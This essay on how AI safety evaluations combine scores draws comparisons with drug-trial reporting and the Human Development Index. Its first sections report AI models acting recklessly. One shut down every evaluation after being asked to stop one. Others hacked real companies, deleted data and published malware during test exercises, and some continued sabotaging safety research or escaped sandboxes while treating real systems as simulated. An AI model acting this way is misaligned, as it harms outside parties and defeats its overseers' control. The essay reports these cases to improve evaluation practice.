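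Anthropic's tests had already missed a problem with early versions of this model. When its staff used these versions for their own work, the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task. For example, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic hadn't known how risky these versions were when it first put them to use. Its automated audit had trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened, and every version scored as less risky than other recent models on tests of the model's inclinations. Anthropic then extended the audit somewhat and reported that the final version had shown no misbehaviour as severe.

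### The June scores for Mythos 5

Mythos 5 followed in June 2026. In the system card, Anthropic rated it about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all the company's other earlier models. On Petri, a public audit tool that also covers other developers' models, Mythos 5 tied with recent Claude models for the best result on nearly all of the six measures.

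The main evidence came from about 2,900 sessions, based on about 1,450 scenarios, in which another AI model played the part of users and tools and tried to provoke bad behaviour. A judge model scored each session from 1 to 10 for several dozen qualities, such as sycophancy or recklessness, and Anthropic reported the averages. The judge scored nearly every session for every quality, which dilutes the results because a conversation about personal finance also received a score for political propaganda. A model that behaved as badly as possible in 1% of sessions and perfectly in the rest would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.09. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, but the dilution also shrinks the differences between models.

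The same document contains narrower tests with less reassuring results:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses malicious coding requests | 90.25% | 95.41% | 95.24% |
| Helps with legitimate or dual-use security requests | 99.64% | 91.12% | 94.84% |
| Refuses malicious tasks on a computer | 85.71% | 93.75% | 81.70% |
| Continues sabotage of safety research that has already begun | 14% | 2% | 1% |

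The first two rows show a familiar trade-off. Mythos 5 has the higher simple average across them, 94.9% compared with 93.3% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos 5 went along with malicious coding requests about twice as often.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the test in the last row. It placed each model partway through a task in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and counted how often the model continued the sabotage. The Institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for ordinary use, where a model may never be in that position.

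Anthropic also restarted real coding sessions from just before the point where a Claude model had done something destructive. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, but the damage tended to be wider, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on both counts. Anthropic mentioned this recklessness in both its summary and its detailed results, so a careful reader could have learned that Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors in some respects, but would have had little reason to expect an attack on a real company.

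### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three break-ins among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth, which its first search had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

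All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find hidden text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 did the same kind of thing after trying and failing to abandon the exercise. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying.

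The incidents involved seven of 481 million runs, or one in 69 million. That rate is so low mostly because the models were rarely able to reach the internet. Anthropic thought that a model could have reached it in 141,006 runs, and the first three incidents account for six of those, or one in 23,500. The rate must be higher still among runs in which a model actually did reach the internet.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems, which the September assessment calls biased reasoning and recklessness.

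Anthropic got some of the evidence for biased reasoning by taking the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from other computers during the incident and showing them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was dealing with a real system for only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but it interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

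The pre-release audit had given Anthropic no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

In the same assessment, Anthropic reported training two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on a few early alignment environments, which are exercises that teach a model to respect limits. In such an exercise, the task may be impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained the other version without these exercises and also trained it to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

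The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests. Its scores were still comparable to Mythos Preview's, and the drop was no larger than the differences Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made a model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them as Mythos 5.

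This was a reasonable decision on the evidence, but a drop within the normal variation between runs can still be real, and the true drop can be larger than the measured one. Suppose scores on a 10-point scale vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the measured drop is also 0.2. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, so the 95% confidence interval for the true drop is −0.35 to 0.75. The true change could be a small improvement or a loss almost four times as large as the one measured.

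Anthropic also had reason to expect some loss, since it had removed training intended to improve alignment. Before publishing the June system card, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote in its published review that staff had anticipated some of the regressions as likely results of improving the model in other ways, and that the draft didn't explain those decisions.

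A company that always accepts an uncertain loss in alignment in exchange for a clear gain in usability can lose a lot of alignment over time. Five real losses of 0.2 points add up to a full point, even if each is too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information", and no longer thinks that they were a major cause of laziness. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed training Mythos 5 from a midway point with a broader set of alignment exercises. On 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the new model averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This doesn't show how much the original choice worsened the score, because the rejected version had only a few early exercises. Anthropic says that leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the misalignment of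 Mythos 5.

### Replaying the incidents

To find out how other models would behave, Anthropic built three kinds of simulated scenario:

- In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted limits. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into someone else's system.
- In the sandbox scenario, the model cannot finish its task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic counted attempts to cross it.
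- The Hugging Face scenario is a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's models. Anthropic counted attacks on a simulated Hugging Face.

The table gives the share of runs with misbehaviour. Anthropic did not calculate the averages in the last column.

| Model | Capture-the-flag | Sandbox escape | Hugging Face | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% | 32.3% |
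| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% | 25.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% | 24.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 11.0% |

Mythos 5.1 has the best average, just ahead of Sonnet 5. But it took severely harmful actions in 33% of capture-the-flag runs, the third-highest rate in the table, compared with 12% for Sonnet 5. With 150 runs per model, the standard error of that 21-point difference is about 4.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

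The plain average gives an attempt to leave a sandbox the same weight as deceiving someone or breaking into another organisation's system. Sonnet 5 moves ahead of Mythos 5.1 if a capture-the-flag failure counts more than about 1.24 times as much as a sandbox failure, and many people would weight it much more heavily than that.

The column of zeros also lowers every model's average by a third. Adding seven more scenarios that no model fails would reduce the average for Mythos 5 from 47% to 14%, with no change in its behaviour. The zeros are still useful information, because the scenario can detect a dangerous model. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the released models attacked it.

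Choosing the model with the lower average for biased reasoning wouldn't have meant choosing the safer one either. On the 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, Opus 4.7 averaged about 4.6 and Mythos 5 about 4, so Opus 4.7 looked slightly worse. But in the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions almost four times as often as Opus 4.7.

Anthropic advises caution about all these rates. The AI model that runs the scenarios tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real use, and the exact order of the models depends on details of the set-up. When the models concluded that they were in a simulation, they were right, and that belief seems to make them more willing to cause harm. In every capture-the-flag run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated at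 least part of the situation as fake. The gap between 33% and 12% is therefore good evidence of how the models behave in these simulations, but weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

### Would a better average have helped?

OpenAI had no score for sycophancy when it evaluated the GPT-4o update, so combining its other scores differently would not have revealed that the update was sycophantic. Comparing user approval when users were right and when they were wrong might have revealed it, but someone would first have had to judge whether the user was right in each conversation, which would have amounted to a new test for sycophancy.

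Anthropic's June tests of Mythos 5 covered recklessness, but not in a long security exercise with contradictory clues and no permitted solution. Reweighting the existing sessions couldn't have made up for the missing ones. Once Anthropic added a suitable scenario, the problem was obvious. Mythos 5 comes out worst in the table whether the three results are combined by mean, median or maximum. A list of the largest regressions could have helped a little by drawing attention to the rise in continued sabotage from 2% to 14%.

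Noise was the main problem in choosing between the two versions. More training runs and more tests of the specific behaviour would have helped. The broad average probably made the choice harder. If the 12 scenarios for biased reasoning had been among the 1,450 in the audit, a difference of 1.3 points on those scenarios alone would have changed the overall average by about 0.01. A separate score for them would have shown the difference, although it would still have been uncertain with only 12 scenarios.

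Of these problems, only the ranking of Mythos 5.1 above Sonnet 5 is purely one of aggregation, and either weighting by severity or reporting the three rates separately would fix it. Anthropic never published or used that average, so the ranking is also the only one that didn't contribute to a real release, and missing tests did more damage in practice than flawed averaging.

These cases can't show how often good scores mislead. We know about them because something went wrong, and developers have little reason to write at length about a model that scored well and then behaved well. The averages may also have been accurate for everyday use. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely to appear when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's problem was more serious in this respect, because the sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations.

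### Newer models and an outside investigation

Anthropic's newer models have improved unevenly. On the biased-reasoning scenarios, Anthropic measured averages of about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. But both models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of capture-the-flag runs, though only after stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also tested the newer models from the points where the original models had been about to do harm. Opus 5 almost always held back in the Mythos 5 case, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 case, and almost never in the internal research model's case. Its average, close to 50%, matches its behaviour in only one of the three cases. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, holding back about 75% to 85% of the time. Each test covered a single step in another model's transcript, so the results are weak evidence of what either model would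 do from the start.

On the broader automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In the capture-the-flag scenario, however, Sonnet 5 behaved better than Mythos 5.1. Despite the improvement over Mythos 5, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

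The three simulated scenarios are now part of Anthropic's standard tests before a release, and the company says it won't trade alignment for usability in this way with more powerful models. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. An outside investigation is particularly useful here because Anthropic's first reading of the incidents, in July, was more favourable to its models than its second.

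## How do medicine and economics report benefits and harms together?

Doctors also have to judge treatments that help most patients and seriously harm a few. Medical journals have had shared rules for reporting such results since 1996. Economists have a similar problem with the Human Development Index, which has merged health, education and income into one number since 1990. Both fields have good ways to present several outcomes together, but researchers often don't use them.

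### Counting harms in a drug trial

The strongest evidence about a treatment usually comes from a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the treatment or to a placebo or the usual care. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a report on such a trial should contain. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, which has 30 items. Under this version, researchers should state their objectives for both benefits and harms, explain how they defined and looked for harms, and report all harms in each group.

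A CONSORT extension, first published in 2004, covers harms in more detail. Under its latest version, *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), researchers should fully define every harm they planned to measure. This makes it harder to choose which harms to mention after seeing the results. Researchers should also report harms they didn't anticipate and explain how they found them. The abstract should cover harms too, because many readers can't get past the paywall.

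Junqueira and colleagues oppose reporting only harms above a cut-off, such as those that affect at least 5% of patients, because this would leave out most rare and severe events. They warn that grouping a serious harm with a milder one, such as bleeding with bruising, can hide the serious one. They want researchers to report zero cases as zero, since a missing line could mean that nobody looked for the harm. They also advise against calling a treatment "safe", because readers may take this to mean that it does no harm.

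They illustrate good reporting with a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. These are four of the 17 harms in their table:

| Harm | Albiglutide (4,717 patients) | Placebo (4,715 patients) | Relative risk | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe low blood sugar | 31 (0.7%) | 55 (1.2%) | 0.56 | −0.5 points |
| Reactions at the injection site | 86 (1.8%) | 29 (0.6%) | 2.96 | +1.2 points |
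| Pancreatitis | 10 (0.2%) | 7 (0.1%) | 1.43 | +0.1 points |
| Thyroid cancer | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The relative risk is the rate with the drug divided by the rate with the placebo. Albiglutide reduced severe low blood sugar by 44%, or about one fewer case for every 200 patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide to the checklist, says that both doctors and the public tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. It therefore recommends reporting both the relative and the absolute effect.

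The last two rows show how little a trial can reveal about rare harms. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of pancreatitis runs from 0.54 to 3.75, so the drug might nearly halve the risk or nearly quadruple it. By the rule of three, zero thyroid cancers among 4,717 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600.

Adding up the four rows gives 127 cases with albiglutide and 91 with the placebo, which makes the drug look 40% more harmful. A doctor would want to know that reactions at the injection site account for more than the whole increase, and that severe low blood sugar was less common with the drug, but the total doesn't show either.

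### Do researchers follow the rules?

CONSORT as a whole seems to have made trial reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of the 27 checklist items more completely than journals that don't. Endorsing journals may also attract more careful researchers, so the review doesn't prove that CONSORT caused the difference.

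Reporting of harms is much worse. Junqueira and colleagues examined earlier reviews covering 522 trials and found that, depending on the item, 9% to 69% of trials reported what the 2004 extension calls for. Reporting had improved only slightly since the extension appeared. They also cite a finding that published reports on psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

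The 2022 update has not yet made a clear difference either. In *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scored 187 trials on 12 items and found a median score of 6. Only 39% of the trials reported the types of serious harm that occurred, and 20% reported when harms began. Trials published from 2023 to 2025 did no better overall than those from 2020 to 2022. This was an early test, because the update came out in April 2023, when many of the later trials must already have been under way. With about 90 trials in each period, the study could also have missed an improvement of ten percentage points on a single item.

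Results in other fields are slightly more encouraging. *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions* (2025) found that reporting appeared to improve over time, although the median trial met only half of the recommendations.

Junqueira and colleagues think one problem is that more than 500 journals endorse the main checklist but few endorse its extensions. The 2025 version therefore moves several questions about harms into the main checklist. Yang and colleagues found more complete reporting in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal's articles. Strict editors may be the reason, though these journals may also receive better papers.

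### Composite endpoints

Even a trial that reports every harm usually needs one main result. If the most important outcome is rare, researchers often use a composite endpoint, such as "death, heart attack or hospital admission", and count each patient who has at least one of these events.

The main advantage of a composite outcome is that it allows a smaller trial. Suppose a treatment reduces every kind of event by a fifth. If 2% of untreated patients die, researchers need about 17,300 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths. If 10% of untreated patients have at least one event in the composite, about 3,200 per group are enough for the same chance of detecting the reduction in the composite.

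But the treatment may not affect all the events equally. In *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, McCoy (2018) describes TIME, a trial that compared drugs with invasive treatment, such as surgery to restore blood flow, in patients aged 75 or over with chronic chest pain. The composite was death, non-fatal heart attack or hospital admission for acute heart trouble. It occurred in 49% of patients on drugs and 19% of those who had invasive treatment. Admissions made up 76% of the events in the first group and 36% in the second. Applying these shares to the two totals gives a rough breakdown:

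| Event | Drugs | Invasive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 37% | 7% |
| Death or heart attack | 12% | 12% |
| Any of these | 49% | 19% |

The whole benefit was in hospital admissions. Avoiding an admission matters, and the invasive group also had larger improvements in quality of life. But a reader who saw only 49% and 19% might think the treatment prevented many deaths.

A composite gives the most weight to its most common component, even if nobody intended this. In *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues (2007) found that the less important components often had higher event rates and larger treatment effects. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (2026) raised the same concern about chronic kidney disease trials.

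Researchers don't always make clear which components of a composite outcome a treatment improved. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (2010) reviewed 40 trials, 16 of which had a statistically significant result for the composite. In 11 of those 16, the abstract wrongly implied that the treatment also improved the most important component.

Regulators can correct such an impression. In the LIFE trial, the blood-pressure drug losartan reduced a composite of death, heart attack and stroke by 13% compared with an older drug, but only the 25% reduction in strokes was statistically significant on its own. McCoy reports that the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the label to claim a benefit for stroke but not for the full composite.

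McCoy recommends relying on a composite outcome only if its components matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to the treatment. Otherwise, doctors should look at the components separately. Different kinds of harmful answers from a language model would usually fail the first two conditions, since insults are milder and more common than instructions for a weapon.

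### The win ratio

A standard composite outcome usually counts only a patient's first event, so someone who goes into hospital in March and dies in June counts as an admission. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) proposes comparing patients in pairs, one from each group, on the most serious outcome first. In a heart failure trial, the patient who dies of heart disease first loses. If that doesn't decide the pair, the patient who goes into hospital first loses, and if that doesn't either, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the treatment's wins divided by its losses.

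Researchers can match patients with similar risks or compare every treated patient with every untreated one. In an invented trial with three patients per group, the second method gives nine pairs:

| Treated patient | Against A (hospital in month 2) | Against B (hospital in month 3) | Against C (no event) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (dies in month 6) | Loss on death | Loss on death | Loss on death |
| E (no event) | Win on hospital | Win on hospital | Tie |
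| F (no event) | Win on hospital | Win on hospital | Tie |

With four wins and three losses, the win ratio is 4 / 3, or 1.33, which favours the treatment even though the only death was in the treated group. The order of outcomes determines which one settles each pair, but a win on hospital admission then counts as much as a loss on death, so admissions can still determine the result if they are common.

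Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, criticise the win ratio for this equal weighting and for ignoring ties. If the treatment wins 40 of 10,000 pairs, loses 20 and ties the rest, the win ratio is 2.0, which suggests a large benefit. The net win rate, which cardiologists call the win difference, is only 0.2%.

The order of outcomes is also a judgement, and a patient who fears a disabling stroke more than death might choose a different order. The editorial *Treatment effects in contemporary cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* (2026) describes the preset order as a possible limitation and concludes that the method can't fully solve the problems of composites. The method can still be informative. When researchers applied it to ADVANCE, a large diabetes trial, they found that deaths from heart disease and kidney damage accounted for most of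 the treatment's effect.

The win ratio has nevertheless become steadily more popular in heart research, according to *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (2024), which also explains how to include repeated hospital stays and quality-of-life scores. The win ratio's main advantage over an ordinary composite is that when two patients are compared, a death always takes priority over a hospital admission, even if the admission happened earlier.

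### A mean that changed the price of a life

The United Nations Development Programme publishes the Human Development Index (HDI) to compare countries. It converts life expectancy, education and income per person into scores between 0 and 1 and combines them. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean:

HDI = (health + education + income) / 3

This treats the three as perfect substitutes, so a country can make up for a very low score in one by a high score in another. The 2010 version uses the geometric mean:

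HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 from the old formula and 0.62 from the new one, which penalises uneven development, as its designers intended.

It also changed the value of each component in a way few people noticed. The new index gives much less weight to long life in poor countries than in rich ones, as Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's development research group, pointed out in a paper later published as *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012).

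For example, a hypothetical poor country has a health score of 0.50 and an income score of 0.10. If its health score falls to 0.45, the old formula requires its income score to rise to 0.15 to keep the HDI unchanged. The new formula depends only on the product of the scores, so 0.111 is enough. Under the new formula, a rich country with 0.90 on both would need to raise its income score to 1.00 to offset the same 10% loss of health. The reform was meant to make losses in one score harder to offset with gains in another, but it let the poor country offset shorter lives with a smaller rise in income than before.

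The weights in the F1 score of safety and usefulness also change with the scores. Ravallion found the opposite problem with education. The new index values an extra year of school at many times what it adds to earnings.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index by arguing that such trade-offs, including the implied price of a longer life, were irrelevant to it. Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that this was inconsistent, because Rodríguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion argues that people need to know the trade-offs in any composite index before they can judge or use it. This seems right even when nobody intends the index to put prices on its components, because a government that wants to move up the ranking will still respond to the trade-offs.

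*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (2017) agrees that the alternative index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. It proposes a third index to combine the advantages of both.

### Testing an index before publishing it

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to such indices. It recommends that developers explain what they want to measure, justify their weights and how they combine the components, and test how much the results depend on these choices. It also recommends publishing the components so that users can see why a country scored well or badly. The handbook treats weights as value judgements, including equal weights, which may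 look neutral.

Suppose country P scores 0.90 for health and 0.60 for both education and income, while country Q scores 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69. With equal weights, P leads by 0.700 to 0.693 on the arithmetic mean, but Q leads by 0.693 to 0.687 on the geometric mean. A sensitivity test would also vary the weights. If education and income split the remaining weight equally, P leads on the arithmetic mean when health has more than 31% of the weight, and on the geometric mean when it has more than 36%. Equal weights give health 33%, which is between these thresholds, so the ranking mostly reflects the choice of formula. The separate scores are more useful because they show that people in P live longer but have less schooling and income.

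### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Tests of language models have one advantage over drug trials. A patient usually gets only one of the treatments, but an evaluator can give every prompt to both models and see which answers became worse.

The win ratio is also easy to apply, with harmlessness compared first and helpfulness used to break ties. On BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues' small corrected model had 119 wins, 42 losses and 537 ties for harmlessness against a larger model. An exact calculation would need both verdicts for each prompt, but if the helpfulness verdicts on the tied prompts matched the overall pattern, they would add about 272 wins and 223 losses. The win ratio would then fall from 2.8 for harmlessness alone to about 1.5, and helpfulness would decide three quarters of the pairs with a winner, even though harmlessness is compared first.

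Absolute risks are harder to generalise from AI safety tests than from medical trials. Trial patients are not a random sample of all patients, and many trials exclude people with other illnesses, but the participants do have the disease in question. Researchers often write or select safety prompts because they are likely to produce harmful answers. With *Safe RLHF*, the share of harmful answers on such prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%, a drop of about 51 percentage points. If only one request in 1,000 resembled those prompts and the rest produced no harmful answers, harmful answers would fall from about 531 to 25 per million requests, or by 0.05 percentage points. The relative reduction would be 95% in both cases. The CONSORT guide describes relative effects as easier to generalise for this reason, but they may not always hold, since a model that has learned to refuse one style of question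 may do much worse on another.

Some users also try to make a model fail, whereas patients rarely try to make a drug harm them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of requests in nine categories and 10% in a tenth. The average across categories is 1.09%, but an attacker who finds the weak category can send only that kind of request and succeed 10% of the time. The closest medical parallel is probably antibiotic resistance, where bacteria adapt to a drug and it becomes less effective than early results suggested.

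The harm may also fall on people who don't get the benefit. A patient who accepts a drug's risks gets its benefits too, but when someone asks a model for malware, that person benefits while strangers who never agreed to the risk are harmed. The user's preference between helpfulness and harmlessness is therefore a poor guide to weighing the two.

Finally, a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so doctors can keep collecting evidence of harms that were too rare or too slow to appear in the trials. Anthropic released three Mythos models within six months in 2026, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. But evaluators can rerun a test on a new model far faster than doctors can run a new trial, and they can turn each failure they find into a test for later versions.

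## What should a report of an alignment gain contain?

Alignment research has no checklist of its own comparable to medicine's CONSORT. A useful one could be short, because researchers already have most of the numbers:

1. What the figure measures, and against which baseline. Researchers should name the prompts, the judge and its instructions, the rule for ties and the model that wrote the competing answers. The same method can look much better with a weaker opponent or a different judge.
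2. How many answers became better, stayed equal and became worse. Readers can calculate any win rate and its standard error from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from a net win rate.
3. The result for every model and test set, because most readers care about one kind of model or one use.
4. Helpfulness and harmlessness separately, along with the over-refusal rate. Otherwise a model that merely refuses more can pass for a safer one.
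5. A confidence interval that allows for other judges and other wordings of their instructions, as well as other prompts. If the claim is about a training method, the interval should also allow for other training runs.
6. The number of severe failures and a description of each. If the test found none, researchers should give the highest failure rate it could have missed.
7. The weights in any composite score, fixed before anyone sees the results, and a check of whether the ranking survives other weights. Researchers who choose the weights afterwards can pick ones that favour their own method.

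When two models answer the same prompts and each gets its own harmful-response rate, one more number helps. Miller recommends publishing the correlation, r, between the two models' scores on individual questions. Readers can then calculate the standard error of the difference from the separate standard errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the earlier example of two models with harmful-response rates of 6% and 4% on 700 shared prompts, r is 0.59, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.75 points. A reader who doesn't know r would have to use 1.2 points.

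### Rewriting the Aligner result

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues summed up Aligner-7B's results on 11 models as average improvements of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness. A version that follows the list as far as their results allow might read:

> Aligner-7B rewrote answers from 11 language models, and GPT-4 compared each rewrite with the original. On 1,400 risky questions, the average net win rate was +21.9% for helpfulness and +23.8% for harmlessness, with a margin of error of at most about 5 points from the choice of questions. Harmlessness was positive for every model on both sets of questions (the lowest net win rate was +2.4%), but helpfulness on one set ranged from −6.6% to +69.4%. On emotional messages and summaries, where GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, the average was +68.9%.

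The margin is a worst case because Ji and colleagues don't give the counts needed for an exact calculation. A score that runs from −1 to +1 and averages d can't have a variance above 1 − d². With d = 0.238 and 1,400 questions, the standard error is at most √(0.943 / 1,400), or 2.6 points, so the 95% interval extends at most 5.1 points either way. This holds even if all 11 models tend to gain on the same questions, but it assumes that the questions are unrelated to each other.

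Several items are still missing. For most of the main comparisons, readers outside the project can't tell how many answers became worse. The margin doesn't include uncertainty from the judge or the training run, because Ji and colleagues relied on GPT-4's verdicts and have no repeated training runs to compare. The four test sets can't measure the over-refusal rate, which requires safe prompts that look dangerous. Since GPT-4 only compared answers, its verdicts don't show how many of the rewrites were severely harmful. An abstract could at least state that the study used one judge model and one training run.

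### These questions, or questions like them?

A report of an alignment gain should state precisely what was measured, which is harder than it looks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has observed that many AI evaluations don't do this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak.

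The standard error of a harmful-answer rate also depends on whether the test prompts are the only ones that matter or a sample from a wider population. Suppose models A and B each give harmful answers to 10% of 700 prompts. A always fails on the same 70 prompts and never on the rest, while B has a 10% chance of failing on any prompt. If only these 700 prompts matter, A's rate has no sampling error, because a second run would give 10% again. B's rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 700), or 1.1 points. If the prompts are a sample from a wider population, the standard error is 1.1 points for both.

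The models also need different repairs. A's developer can study the 70 prompts, but B's developer has no such list. A user who asks each question ten times will get at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions from B, compared with 10% from A. Evaluators need several answers per prompt to tell A and B apart.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for this kind of analysis. In its simplest form, such a model sets

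log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

where p is the chance of a correct answer, and it treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. An evaluator can then estimate how much of the variation lies between questions and how much lies between repeated answers to one question. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered individual questions about tables more consistently than individual questions about logic, which the averages don't show.

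The method often produces narrower intervals than a simple average does, but it needs more assumptions. Keller and colleagues therefore want evaluators to disclose their assumptions.

### The case against one safety score

*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban, argues that evaluators shouldn't merge capability, safe behaviour and openness about testing into one score. Ulurmak and Kurban illustrate this with public evidence on ten models. These are the figures for two of them, on scales where 1 is best:

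| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Resists a single attack | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Resists 100 attempts | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Avoids sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Protects privacy | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Transparency | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ease of outside auditing | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average of all six | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Average of the four behaviours | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Half of the gap between the two models disappears when the average covers only behaviour. Transparency and auditing are important, but they describe the developer's practices, and publishing more doesn't make a model harder to attack. Llama 4 also does better on 100 attempts, which might matter most to a company facing persistent attackers.

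The table also lets a reader test whether a ranking survives other weights. If the other three behaviours share the remaining weight equally, Llama 4 overtakes Claude Opus 4.5 on behaviour once resistance to 100 attempts has more than 51% of the weight. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, and a reader who gives that measure a third of the weight can rely on it if the figures are accurate. However, Ulurmak and Kurban warn against using the table to rank models, because they collected the figures from tests with different methods and estimated 13 of the 70 basic ones. Llama 4's score for 100 attempts is one of the uncertain figures.

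They propose three separate records instead. The behavioural record would cover the tasks, attacks, number of attempts, judges, uncertainty, usefulness and over-refusal. The provenance record would identify the exact version of the model and mark any estimated values. The assurance record would name who ran the tests, what access they had and how they handled conflicts of interest. The provenance and assurance records go beyond the seven items above. They would be sensible additions for commercial models, since a company can change the model behind a product without renaming the product.

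Ulurmak and Kurban don't rule out combining scores, but they think the decision at hand should justify the weights. This condition is reasonable, and a general-purpose safety score can't meet it.

### What existing guidance asks for

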